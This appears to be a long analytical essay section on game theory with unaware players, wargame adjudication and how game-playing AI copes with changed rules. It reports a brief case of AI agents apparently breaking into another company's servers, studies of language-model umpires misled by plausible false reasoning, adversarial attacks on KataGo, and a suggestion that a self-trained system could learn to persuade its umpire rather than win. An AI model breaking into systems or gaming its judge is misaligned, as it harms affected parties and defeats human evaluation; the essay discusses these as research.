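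Alice believes that Bob doesn't know about her move a3. If Bob sees only the top two rows, the best outcome for both is a1 with b2, so Alice expects him to play b2 and plans to play a3, for a payoff of 4. But Bob has heard about a3 and knows that Alice thinks it is secret, so he expects a3 and plays b3. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1, although each would get 2 in the game's only equilibrium, the pair of moves where neither player would switch alone. A larger game that covers cases like this has to include each side's beliefs about which moves the other knows, as well as the moves themselves.

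Theorists can write such a game, and their results are the best support for the objection. Halpern and Rêgo proved that for every game with unaware players there is a standard game whose equilibria correspond one for one with the original's. Their construction in effect treats the same player under two different views of the game as two different players. Feinberg also translated games with unaware players into games of Harsanyi's kind, but the match is imperfect because the usual equilibrium concept for Harsanyi's games permits more behaviour than Feinberg's own.

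Writing rule changes into a larger game, however, requires a complete list of them. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, describe hypergame analysis as providing the larger game that is really being played, whether or not the players are aware of it. They add that past conflicts are easier to analyse because the fog of war has cleared. Bennett and Dando, for example, could include the German advance through the Ardennes in their model because it had already happened.

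### Moves that players discover

After a surprise, the conflict continues and the surprised side knows something new. Schipper modelled this process, building on a 2013 framework by Schipper, Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier. The framework describes a situation with several game trees, some with more branches than others, and at each point assigns each player the tree that player can currently imagine.

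In Schipper's simplest example, an employer can do a job alone or delegate it to an agent. The employer knows of two things the agent might do, and would rather delegate in either case. The agent has a third option that the employer doesn't know about, which pays the agent 10 and the employer nothing. The employer delegates, the agent takes the third option, and the employer discovers that it exists. The next time they meet, the game is different even though the job hasn't changed, and the employer's rational choice is to work alone.

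Some earlier theorists called the first round an equilibrium. Schipper objects that an equilibrium should be able to last, and that playing this one immediately destroys it. Schipper therefore links the games into what the paper calls a discovery supergame. Each state of the supergame is a whole game with its own pattern of awareness, and what the players' moves reveal determines which game comes next.

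Every such process eventually reaches a game in which play reveals nothing new. Schipper's proof is that the number of possible games is finite and players never forget a discovery, so the sequence cannot cycle. Players may still lack full knowledge when it ends. If rational players have no reason to make a certain move, their opponents may never learn that it exists, and both sides can settle into a stable pattern while holding different views of the situation. The proof also assumes a finite set of moves that never changes. Where opponents keep inventing weapons or legal instruments, the conflict may end long before play becomes stable.

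The discovery supergame is the larger game that the objection requires, and its rules are fixed. But Schipper insists that it is the analyst's model. Schipper writes that it would be absurd to suppose that players choose an optimal strategy for it, since they would have to be aware of everything in it and would have nothing left to discover.

### What an unlisted move costs

A small calculation shows how much depends on which moves are listed. Blue must choose between two policies, X and Y, and knows of two moves Red could make in reply. Red also has a third move that is not on Blue's list.

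| | Red's first known move | Red's second known move | Red's unlisted move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue plays X** | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| **Blue plays Y** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One choice *dominates* another if it does better whatever the opponent does. On Blue's list, X dominates Y because it gives Blue 2 instead of 1 in both columns. Dominance is normally the safest kind of reasoning in game theory because Blue doesn't have to guess Red's intentions or move, but it still requires a full list of Red's possible moves.

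Now let *p* be the chance that Red makes the third move. On average X is worth

2(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 2 − 7*p*,

and Y is worth 1. So Y is better whenever 2 − 7*p* is less than 1, that is, whenever *p* is greater than 1/7, or about 14 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, X is still ahead by 1.3 to 1, and at 20 per cent it is behind by 0.6 to 1. Red's move is not like bad weather, either. If Red gains from Blue's losses and expects Blue to play X, Red will make the third move whenever it is available. The relevant chance is then the chance that Red has such a move at all, which may be a good deal higher than the frequency with which Blue has seen it.

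If Blue has thought of the third move, this calculation settles the question and the larger-game objection is right, because the rule change was a missing column that Blue has now added. But someone had to choose the −5 in that column. With a loss of 98, the threshold would have been one in a hundred instead of one in seven, and with a payoff of 0 it would have been one in two. A Blue that has never thought of the move has no way to choose among these numbers.

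Halpern and Rêgo model a player who suspects there is a move they cannot name by adding a "virtual" move to that player's picture of the game. The payoffs after this move express whatever the player believes about what would follow. They compare this to a chess program, which looks ahead to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position. Blue has a weaker basis for its estimates, since a chess program's come from long experience of positions under the same rules. Schipper acknowledges that the payoffs after an imagined move are part of the description of the game, and that the theory does not explain how a player arrives at them.

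Blue could sensibly look at how damaging past surprises have been, but that would not settle the choice between X and Y, because a general expectation of nasty surprises counts against both policies. To prefer Y, Blue needs some reason to think that this surprise would hurt X more, which is hard to find without some idea of what the surprise is.

Surprises can also benefit the players. Schipper discusses a game, suggested by a reviewer, in which a player can stop at once, for a payoff of 4 to each side, or go on and take an option that seems to guarantee each side 3. The other player has a hidden reply that would leave both better off than stopping, but a player unaware of it would see stopping as clearly better. A player who suspects "something" will go on if they value it highly enough and stop if they value it at little, so suspicion alone does not favor either caution or boldness.

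### Can caution replace the list?

A defender of the larger game could reply that Blue can avoid the −5 without assigning any probabilities, by choosing Y because it never does badly. If Blue can cap the harm from any move Red might make, the length of Red's list doesn't matter. Halpern and Rêgo mention that people may show similar caution: a side that suspects its enemy has a move it cannot conceive of may make peace overtures, and a person who expects to learn of new options may delay a decision.

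This works well for some problems. Someone who walks into a casino with £100 and no credit cannot lose more than £100 at the tables, no matter how clever the cheating is. A three-month grain reserve protects a country whether submarines, mines or a dock strike stop its imports. Rule 113 of Nomic also caps losses, since a player may always forfeit and no penalty may be worse than losing.

But "Y still yields 1" is a claim about a move nobody has listed, so Blue needs a reason from outside the list to believe it. The gambler has one because the rest of the money is at home. The French plan of 1940 was cautious in a different sense, since it guarded against every attack the French thought possible but not against the one they did not think possible. The grain store, too, protects only against surprises that affect the food supply.

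In a conflict, the opponent can also try to remove the cap on losses. Schelling's account of escalation implies that a government that stakes one island may find it has put far more at risk. No referee will let it end the conflict by forfeiting. A cautious Blue also gives up one point in every contest in which the surprise does not come, so if the third move turns up less than once in seven times, it does worse on average than a careless Blue. Cautious policies are therefore a good answer where something outside the contest limits the harm and caution sacrifices few points, but a poor one where an opponent can change that limit.

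The larger-game objection is right that game theory can describe any rule change as a move in a larger game. People can also add any change they have thought of before the conflict starts, which covers many real cases. German leaders had considered unrestricted submarine warfare long before they chose it, and a ministry that asks an AI service for a tariff schedule can also ask how the schedule would perform if the other side cut off a mineral. But the objection does not give participants a complete list of possible changes, so for them the conflict is still not a game with fixed rules. A system that has mastered a game containing every change its designers could think of is still vulnerable to changes they did not think of.

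That leaves a narrower form of step three intact but does little to support step four, the claim that success under contestable rules requires persistently pursuing an open-ended goal. Schipper assumes that each player maximises the payoff of the current game and gives no weight to later ones, yet the employer still adapts after one bad experience. The employer carries only knowledge of a move from one game to the next, and a bounded system could receive that knowledge with its next set of instructions.

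To keep the mathematics manageable, Schipper assumed that players are impatient. This excludes an important kind of behaviour, which is making a doubtful move just to see how the other side replies. Such an experiment puts a player at a disadvantage now and may help only in later rounds, so an impatient player has little reason to try it. Schipper leaves these experiments, and the longer view that would justify them, to future research.

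## How do war-gamers handle moves their rules did not foresee?

Unlike a theorist, a war-gamer can't leave open what an unlisted move would be worth. When a player in a military wargame does something the designers never thought of, somebody has to decide what happens next, often within minutes, because the other side is waiting to reply. This is called *adjudication*, and armies have argued about how to do it for two centuries.

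### The rulebook and the umpire

In the 1820s a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, showed the chief of the General Staff a game called Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"). Two sides moved blocks representing military units across a detailed map. They gave orders to an umpire, who revealed enemy units only when a real commander could have seen them. When units fought, the umpire rolled dice and looked up the losses in printed tables.

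This was *rigid* Kriegsspiel. The same attack had the same chance of success whoever ordered it, so a lieutenant could beat a colonel and the colonel could not blame the umpire. According to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), by a Monash University researcher who also runs a wargaming consultancy, many umpires had given up the tables for their own judgement by the 1870s because the rules were too slow for real operations. This *free* Kriegsspiel was faster, and an umpire could rule on anything a player thought of, but everything depended on the umpire. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, quotes an old complaint that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!"

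Suppose a player orders engineers to breach a dyke and flood the road the enemy is using, and the rulebook has no table for floods. The US Naval War College's handbook for war-gamers, which Epstein cites, describes three ways to proceed. Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine results, so the umpire has to forbid the flood or treat it as something in the tables, such as a minefield. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the minefield result and may then change or overrule it. Under free adjudication, the umpire decides the result from professional experience, considering how high the river is, how long the water would take to reach the road, and whether trucks could get through.

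The handbook treats who takes part in the decision as a separate matter. In closed adjudication the umpires decide alone, while in open adjudication the players are present and discuss the result. A player who knows the area can then point out that the road runs along an embankment. This brings in more knowledge, but it comes from people who also want to win.

Matrix games, a common modern type, have no list of moves. A player proposes any action and gives reasons why it would work, others give reasons why it would not, and a die roll often settles the matter. The rules set out how the group judges a move, but the group relies on its own knowledge to decide what the move would do. Tom Mouat, a British wargame designer, recommends that everyone estimate the odds independently, reveal their estimates at the same moment and, in small groups, use the median. If five people say 30, 40, 50, 60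 and 90 per cent, the action has a 50 per cent chance, just as it would if the highest estimate were 60.

Any method that can handle so many unforeseen moves gives someone a great deal of power. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein quotes, argued in 2013 that the adjudicator is the "dominant player" rather than an impartial controller, and that analysts should study the adjudicator's behaviour as closely as the players'.

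### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over an adjudicator's ruling comes from Millennium Challenge 2002, which Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history. The three-week exercise ended on 15 August 2002, cost $250 million, and involved about 13,500 participants at 17 simulation sites and nine training grounds. Joint Forces Command, which ran it, wanted to test a concept called rapid decisive operations, in which American forces with better information than the enemy would win quickly. The American side, Blue, had the equipment that planners expected it to have five years later. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the forces of an unnamed adversary.

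Van Riper chose communication methods that gave Blue little to intercept. According to The Spokesman-Review, Red sent sensitive messages by courier and signalled to its aircraft with lanterns instead of radio. Early in the game, Red struck first at a fleet of 16 American ships, attacking from commercial vessels and by other unconventional means. The attacks defeated the battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains and publishes government documents. The simulated losses were an aircraft carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships.

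Red wanted to press its advantage, but an adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war and that all but four of the ships would return to the game. The controllers then put limits on Red. By Van Riper's account, they told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, to hold its fire while aircraft brought in American airborne troops and marines, and to reveal the positions of some of its units. They also barred some of its weapons, and Blue won.

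Van Riper told the reporter Sean Naylor that the exercise "was almost entirely scripted". Naylor published the charge in the *Army Times* the day after the exercise ended, in a story that Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) partly reproduces. Many war-gamers agree. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), whose co-author Gary Anderson served on the Red team, reports that teachers of wargaming have used the exercise for years as a model of how not to do it. Joint Forces Command's own after-action report supports much of this criticism. In a passage that The Tenth Man Podcast quotes, the command wrote that Red's freedom was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

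Vice Admiral Marty Mayer defended the command's decisions, saying that Red had been free in some parts of the exercise and constrained in others so that the experiment and certain training events could go ahead. There were many such events. Congress had asked for live forces as well as simulated ones, and the Air Force had included its own experiment in the exercise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* reports that in this experiment stealth aircraft broke through the enemy's air defences so that other forces could follow. The experiment therefore needed an enemy with air defences. If Blue's fleet had stayed sunk, thousands of people at the nine training grounds would have had much less to do.

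This is a good reason to restore the ships, but the adjudicator gave a different one. The controllers could have recorded that Red sank 16 ships and announced a restart for the sake of training. Instead, the adjudicator ruled that the attack would not have happened, which removed the result from the record even though it bore directly on the concept being tested. Captain John Carman, a spokesman for the command, nevertheless said afterwards that the exercise had validated all the major concepts.

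Admitting defeat would not have made the exercise a failure by its official standard. Van Riper's report of 12 August 2002, available as the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2024), quotes the definition of success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. The sinking of the fleet was a strong reason to revise it.

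The adjudicator could still have been right about the attack, because a clever player may win by exploiting a flaw in the simulation that a real enemy could not. Umpires therefore need the power to throw out a result, and outsiders can judge how they used it only if umpires record their reasoning. A 2004 study of how wargames go wrong, from the research organisation CNA, recommended that umpires write down the main assumptions behind each ruling.

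The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) treated the charge of scripting as contested and recalled a worse case. In the Japanese navy's wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the American side sank several Japanese carriers. The umpires cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend the senior officers who had planned the operation. Japan lost four carriers in the actual battle.

### Language models as umpires

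Computers can take over some of the work of both kinds of Kriegsspiel. Simulation removes the old objection that rigid adjudication is slow. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, the largest wargame in the Naval War College's history. It ran 20 hours a day for nine days with more than 700 players, and computer models of combat were central to the adjudication. But a combat model, like a printed table, covers only what its builders put into it. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, argues that adding such technology does not necessarily make a wargame more rigorous.

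Language models make free adjudication easier, since they can rule on any move a player can describe. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted the games partly by how much creativity they allow players and how much they allow adjudicators. Older automated games gave little to either group, because players chose from a fixed menu.

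In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a war-gaming system in which language models can play allies and adversaries, advise human players, introduce unexpected events and decide outcomes. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how In-Q-Tel and the CIA have used it. The system can respond to any move. Brennan and colleagues write that to do this, it must generate outcomes that "no one planned for" but that still make sense within the game, an ability they describe as hallucination with a purpose.

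In a game in April 2025, six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. These figures measure how useful the players found the advice, not whether the system's rulings were sound. In earlier tests, a small model called Mistral 7B often steered towards diplomatic negotiation even when instructed to play a different character. An AI umpire with the same leaning could rule that negotiations succeed more often than they should.

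The Army War College used human umpires, with a language model to assist them. In a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, faculty members fed both teams' plans into the model, which looked for where the plans collided and recommended outcomes. When large battles followed, the faculty decided who had won and the model estimated the losses. In one turn it estimated that China had lost about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades in a failed southern landing. The model sometimes invented facts, and instructors corrected its reports before the students saw them. Nobody had told it how to judge a plan, but its criteria, such as how well a plan involved allies, resembled the college's curriculum. This is unsurprising because the faculty had loaded it with course material, but it means the model would judge even a plan unlike anything in the course by the course's standards.

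### How often do the rulings change?

Epstein's paper of October 2026 measures how far an AI umpire's rulings depend on the method of adjudication. It uses 378 actions from nine games in a series run by Epstein's consultancy. The games dealt with the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Players in seven roles, including the laboratory, its regulator and the investigators, acted from a fixed script. Each action came with a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against, and a twenty-sided die decided whether it worked.

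Under the rigid method, a formula set the number that the die had to reach:

difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage) ÷ 5 + 1.

The number of arguments in favour, minus the number against, was then added to the roll, up to three either way. Resources could also change the roll. In one example, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance, so the difficulty was 9. The die showed 10, the rules added 2, and the action succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action under the free method, it set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing. This lowered the chance of success from 70 per cent to 45, and the same roll failed.

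Under the semi-rigid method, a model started from the formula and could adjust it, giving reasons. Epstein kept every die roll the same, so only a different ruling could change the outcome. Epstein also ran the same model twice on the same actions and compared two models.

| Share of outcomes that changed | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
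| Claude Opus 5 replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 17.5% |

Each game had 42 actions. Rerunning the same umpire would reverse its rulings on about one to three of them under the semi-rigid method and about six or seven under the free method. Replacing one company's model with another's changed only about 3 percentage points more of the rulings than a repeat run did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. How much freedom the umpire had mattered more than which model was used.

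These reversals mostly cancel out in the overall success rate, so checking only whether the umpire was too generous would miss them. Epstein also tried a panel of four models, taking the median of their estimates. Compared with the formula, the panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279.

The reversals affected some of the exercise's conclusions. In six of the nine games under the formula, a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, but that result rested on only 15 rulings, and the number of games changed every time Epstein reran a model. The conclusion that the parties would adopt a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every umpire's first run and in eight games in one repeat. In a real crisis game, a single ruling is likely to decide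 the surprising move that everyone remembers.

The models' answers also did not show which rulings were fragile. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel did not predict which of its outcomes would differ from the formula's.

Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so the experiment measures their stability, not their accuracy. The formula always gives the same ruling, but it relies on the player's own estimate of the odds, so it is a poor guide to a move that nobody has tried. Epstein has proposed asking two human war-gamers to rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings, but has not yet done so.

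When a game has published rules, an umpire's ruling can be clearly wrong. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees of a tabletop role-playing game. When players described their moves neutrally, the models ruled wrongly 3.63 per cent of the time on average. When players gave reasoning that sounded logical but was false, the error rate rose to 17.05 per cent, and for GPT-5.4 it rose by nearly 35 percentage points. Appeals to authority also raised the error rate, but by less. Matrix games reward players for giving good reasons, so an umpire who can't tell good reasons from merely plausible ones seriously weakens them.

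### Escalation and imagination

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use a wargame run with language models to inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case, meaning a documented, auditable argument that the use is safe. Matlin's concern is that a model's words determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. Three of the five resulting risks Matlin lists, "decision laundering", "adjudication opacity" and "role collapse", also exist with human umpires. Critics of Millennium Challenge could call their complaint decision laundering, since a choice somebody had already made ended up looking like a finding.

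The fourth is escalation through adjudication. Suppose a player orders a destroyer to follow a tanker closely, and the umpire rules that the ships collide and eleven sailors die. The other side now has to respond to the deaths, so the conflict has escalated without either player choosing it. An analyst who reads only the moves may conclude that the players were reckless. Games can also produce such accidents by design. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that in a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between language models, some 86 per cent of matches included at least one escalation beyond what the players intended. Designers can count accidents that are written into the rules and turn them off, but an accident that an umpire makes up while telling a story is much harder to separate from the players' own decisions.

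Matlin's fifth is failure of strategic imagination, which is the problem of unawareness again, now in the umpire. In the earlier example, Blue would lose 5 to Red's unlisted move, and in an open wargame the umpire chooses that number. A player can propose any move, but if the umpire does not see what it would do, the umpire will rule that it had little effect. A human umpire can fail in this way too, and the adjudicator of 2002 may have done so.

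Matlin concludes that open-ended wargames are useful today mainly for finding faults in AI systems that will influence decisions. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game as a professional does, though most of the argument concerns models as players, which hold no grudges and do not forget things as people do. Yet in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a practising war-gamer describes AI help with adjudication as already fairly normal, and welcomes the chance to run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and dice.

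Thousands of runs show how much depends on luck, but if the same model umpires all of them, any effect it overlooks will be missing from every run. A system that learned strategy by playing millions of open wargames against itself would have the same problem. It would become very good at making moves its umpire accepts, and since false reasoning can sway such umpires, some of what it learned might be how to persuade the umpire rather than how to win a war. In Go, the umpire's judgment can't differ from the actual result, because the rules define what winning is. A real war has no umpire, so a plan that has only persuaded one is still untested against an enemy.

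Judging unforeseen moves does not seem to require the lasting goals that step four of the argument for goal-directed agents calls for. An umpire needs wide knowledge and some imagination, and each task ends with a ruling. An interest in the outcome is a handicap, as the umpires before Midway showed. Inventing unforeseen moves may be a better test of step four. The best-known example in modern wargaming came from Van Riper, who was assigned to defend an imaginary country for three weeks, but he also brought a career's worth of experience and strong, long-held opinions about American doctrine.

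## What happens to game-playing AI when the rules change?

Much of Scharre's evidence that game-playing systems are brittle comes from OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 in 2018 and 2019. Scharre doesn't specify who has to adapt when a game changes. Engineers can modify the system, somebody can rerun its search under the new rules, or the system can work out the new rules while it plays. An army whose enemy has just done something new would want the last option, because the others take time. We can't tell from the older systems whether a lasting goal would also help, because none of them had one. OpenAI Five, for example, counted consequences over a horizon of about 14 minutes at most.

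### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned by playing against itself over ten months and chose an action about 20,000 times per game. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let one player control several units.

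OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days to see whether inventive opponents could find a way to beat it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams. The win rate is slightly inflated because OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some abandoned before the main game had begun. Without those games, the system won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99 per cent.

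These games tested the system against unfamiliar opponents under familiar rules, but an earlier match put it in a less familiar position. In August 2018, after OpenAI Five had won two games with heroes it had picked itself, OpenAI let the audience pick its heroes for the third, and they deliberately chose a bad line-up. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9 per cent before play began and rose to 17 per cent at one point, and that it lost after 36 minutes.

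Scharre treats this loss as a sign of brittleness, because the system kept using its usual tactics with heroes that did not suit them. But the forecast of 2.9 per cent mostly reflects a weak line-up, because the system learned to make forecasts from games against itself, in which both sides are equally skilled. Strong human players might have lost with that line-up too, though they might have got more out of some of the heroes. Berner and colleagues mention that the final system rated one hero, Earthshaker, lower than people do, because it had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities.

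Later that month, OpenAI changed a rule for two games at a tournament in Vancouver. Until then each hero had its own courier, an indestructible unit that delivers items, and OpenAI Five had developed a style of constant attack that relied on a steady supply of healing items. In Vancouver it played under the normal rule of one courier per team, which the enemy can kill. It had trained under this rule for less than a week, and it lost both games. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not think the courier was to blame. The opponents were also much stronger than those in the earlier match, so the two games don't show whether the rule change mattered.

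Engineers used a method they called "surgery" to keep training the same system after a change instead of starting again. Suppose that they want to give the system three new pieces of information. One layer of its neural network computes

y = Wx,

where x is the list of inputs and W is a table of learned weights. Three more inputs require three more columns in W, and the engineers filled them with zeros. The new inputs then have no effect at first, so the system plays exactly as it did before, and further training moves the weights away from zero wherever the new information proves useful.

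Engineers had to introduce new actions more carefully. Dota 2 lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back immediately, and at first a hand-written script made this decision for the system. When they handed the decision to the system all at once, it made worse choices than the script had. It then began to adjust its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused the action. The engineers learned to phase in such changes, gradually raising the share of training games that used them from none to all.

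OpenAI performed more than twenty of these operations in ten months. Scharre is only partly right about them. Berner and colleagues list 15 major changes, and just three were updates from Valve, the game's publisher. The others were OpenAI's own changes, such as enlarging the network or supporting more heroes. When Valve did update the game, the old system usually played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly with more training. One update came eight days before the match against the world champions.

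The repeated changes did leave OpenAI Five weaker than a system trained only on the final version of the game. After the match, OpenAI trained such a system from scratch with about a fifth of the computing, and it came to beat OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games. However, OpenAI roughly estimated that starting again after each change would have taken 40 months. In every case, engineers and further training adapted the system to the changes. Within a single game, OpenAI Five could remember what had happened, but it could not revise how it played.

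### Go, where no rule changed

A system can meet an unfamiliar situation even if the rules stay the same. Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and a program that learns by playing itself trains only on those that its own style of play leads to.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such situations in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, which it could consult to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could make only legal moves. Because it never had to beat any other opponent, it learned KataGo's weaknesses without learning to play Go well.

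The first attacker exploited the way a game ends. It got KataGo to pass too early, passed in reply, and won on points, because the counting rule gave KataGo nothing for territory that still contained a few of the attacker's stray stones. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, that is, without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and trained the attacker again.

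The new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. It let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring and captured it. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough positions to play at a superhuman level, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. Yet most amateurs can beat this attacker. Human experts have also learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

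David Wu, KataGo's developer, began adding examples of the ring to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The improved KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but attackers with some further training beat it again. One won 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another found a different kind of trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from recovering. That attacker won 91 per cent of games against the network of December 2023, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

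For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. By the end, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than a twentieth of the computation used for the defender, then beat it in 81 per cent of games at a modest level of search. The third defence used a different type of neural network, which reached professional strength but also lost to the ring attack.

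To a human, the versions of the ring that defeated KataGo differ only in small ways, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo seems to have learned how to deal with the versions in its many training examples, but not the general idea that connects them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the opponent shares all of KataGo's weaknesses and so never exploits them.

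Fixed rules do not guarantee familiar situations. Some of the weakness that Scharre associates with the open-ended world also appears on a Go board with 361 points. But neither the attackers nor KataGo adapted during play. People retrained the programs on both sides, and the side that retrained second won.

### EURISKO and the tournament organisers

In the early 1980s, the organisers of a gaming tournament changed their rules after a program won, by most accounts to prevent it from winning again. Valve's updates, by contrast, were unrelated to OpenAI Five.

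The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, and nearly everything known about the program comes from him. It applied rules of thumb to problems in several fields and also to the rules of thumb themselves, so that it could rewrite those that gave poor results. In 1981 Lenat used it to enter a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each entrant had a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships. Long, detailed rules set the prices of engines, armour and weapons and the trade-offs between them. The fleets then fought each other.

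EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and used the features that winning fleets shared to propose new designs. It ran overnight on many computers at Xerox, and in the morning Lenat went through the results and threw out the bad ideas. He later gave the program about 40 per cent of the credit for the win, but insisted that neither could have won alone.

One rule of thumb from this search was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. Most entrants built about twenty large, fast ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, a little short of the maximum, nearly all of them slow and armed with many small weapons. Its opponents could destroy them, but not fast enough, and Lenat won.

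The organisers published new rules for 1982 only shortly before the event. The agility of the whole fleet now mattered, and one damaged ship could slow all the others. EURISKO blew up its own damaged ships to make the rest of the fleet agile again, and Lenat won a second time. Since changing the moves and their effects had failed, the organisers changed who could play. They let it be known that they would stop holding the tournament if Lenat entered again, and he withdrew.

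EURISKO adapted to the new rules by running its search again, with a person guiding it. The search could restart quickly because rules of thumb from the first year still applied in the second, and because the organisers had written down the new rules, so EURISKO could simulate battles under them before the tournament began. Britain had no such written rules from Germany in 1917. It's also hard to tell how much of the second victory came from the program and how much from Lenat, who by then had a year's experience of what the program was good for.

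### Games without instructions

More recent tests require a system to discover the rules by playing. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests created by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each game is turn-based and played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both what the moves do and what counts as winning. Later levels are harder puzzles that combine what the player has learned. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a six-game preview from 2025 in which each new level also introduced new mechanics, so a player who understood one level still had more to discover in the next.

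In the preview a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, and the number of steps only broke ties. The full version penalises blind trial and error much more heavily. For each level, the scorers divide the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the human baseline is 10 actions and a system takes 100, so it scores (10/100)<sup>2</sup>, or 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A score of 100 per cent means that the system finished every level and was at least as efficient overall as the human baseline.

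In the spring of 2026, people could solve all the games, while AI systems scored below 1 per cent. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) attributes this gap to poor exploration habits rather than weak reasoning. Memory also accounted for part of the gap. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when the software around it kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew long.

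Scores then rose very quickly. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers results released on 4 December. In the standard setup, a model can carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other setup uses an adapter for each company's models that preserves their reasoning between moves.

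| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not given |

A separate competition, whose winning programs anyone can download and run offline, ended with a best score of 72.56 per cent.

In these games the model itself adapts during play. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the position. In one game its notes recorded the level, which way a hub was facing and how long each mechanism was. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Other researchers design software to work this way. The system in *Schema* (2026), for example, writes the rules it discovers as a program. Scharre's 2023 description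 no longer fits models that can do this, at least in puzzles of this size.

The gap between the two columns shows how much performance depends on carrying knowledge from one move to the next. Like Schipper's employer, the system carries forward what it has learned, but this kind of persistence ends with the game. A model that scores 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 has adapted to new rules and new definitions of winning in dozens of games without having a goal that connects them.

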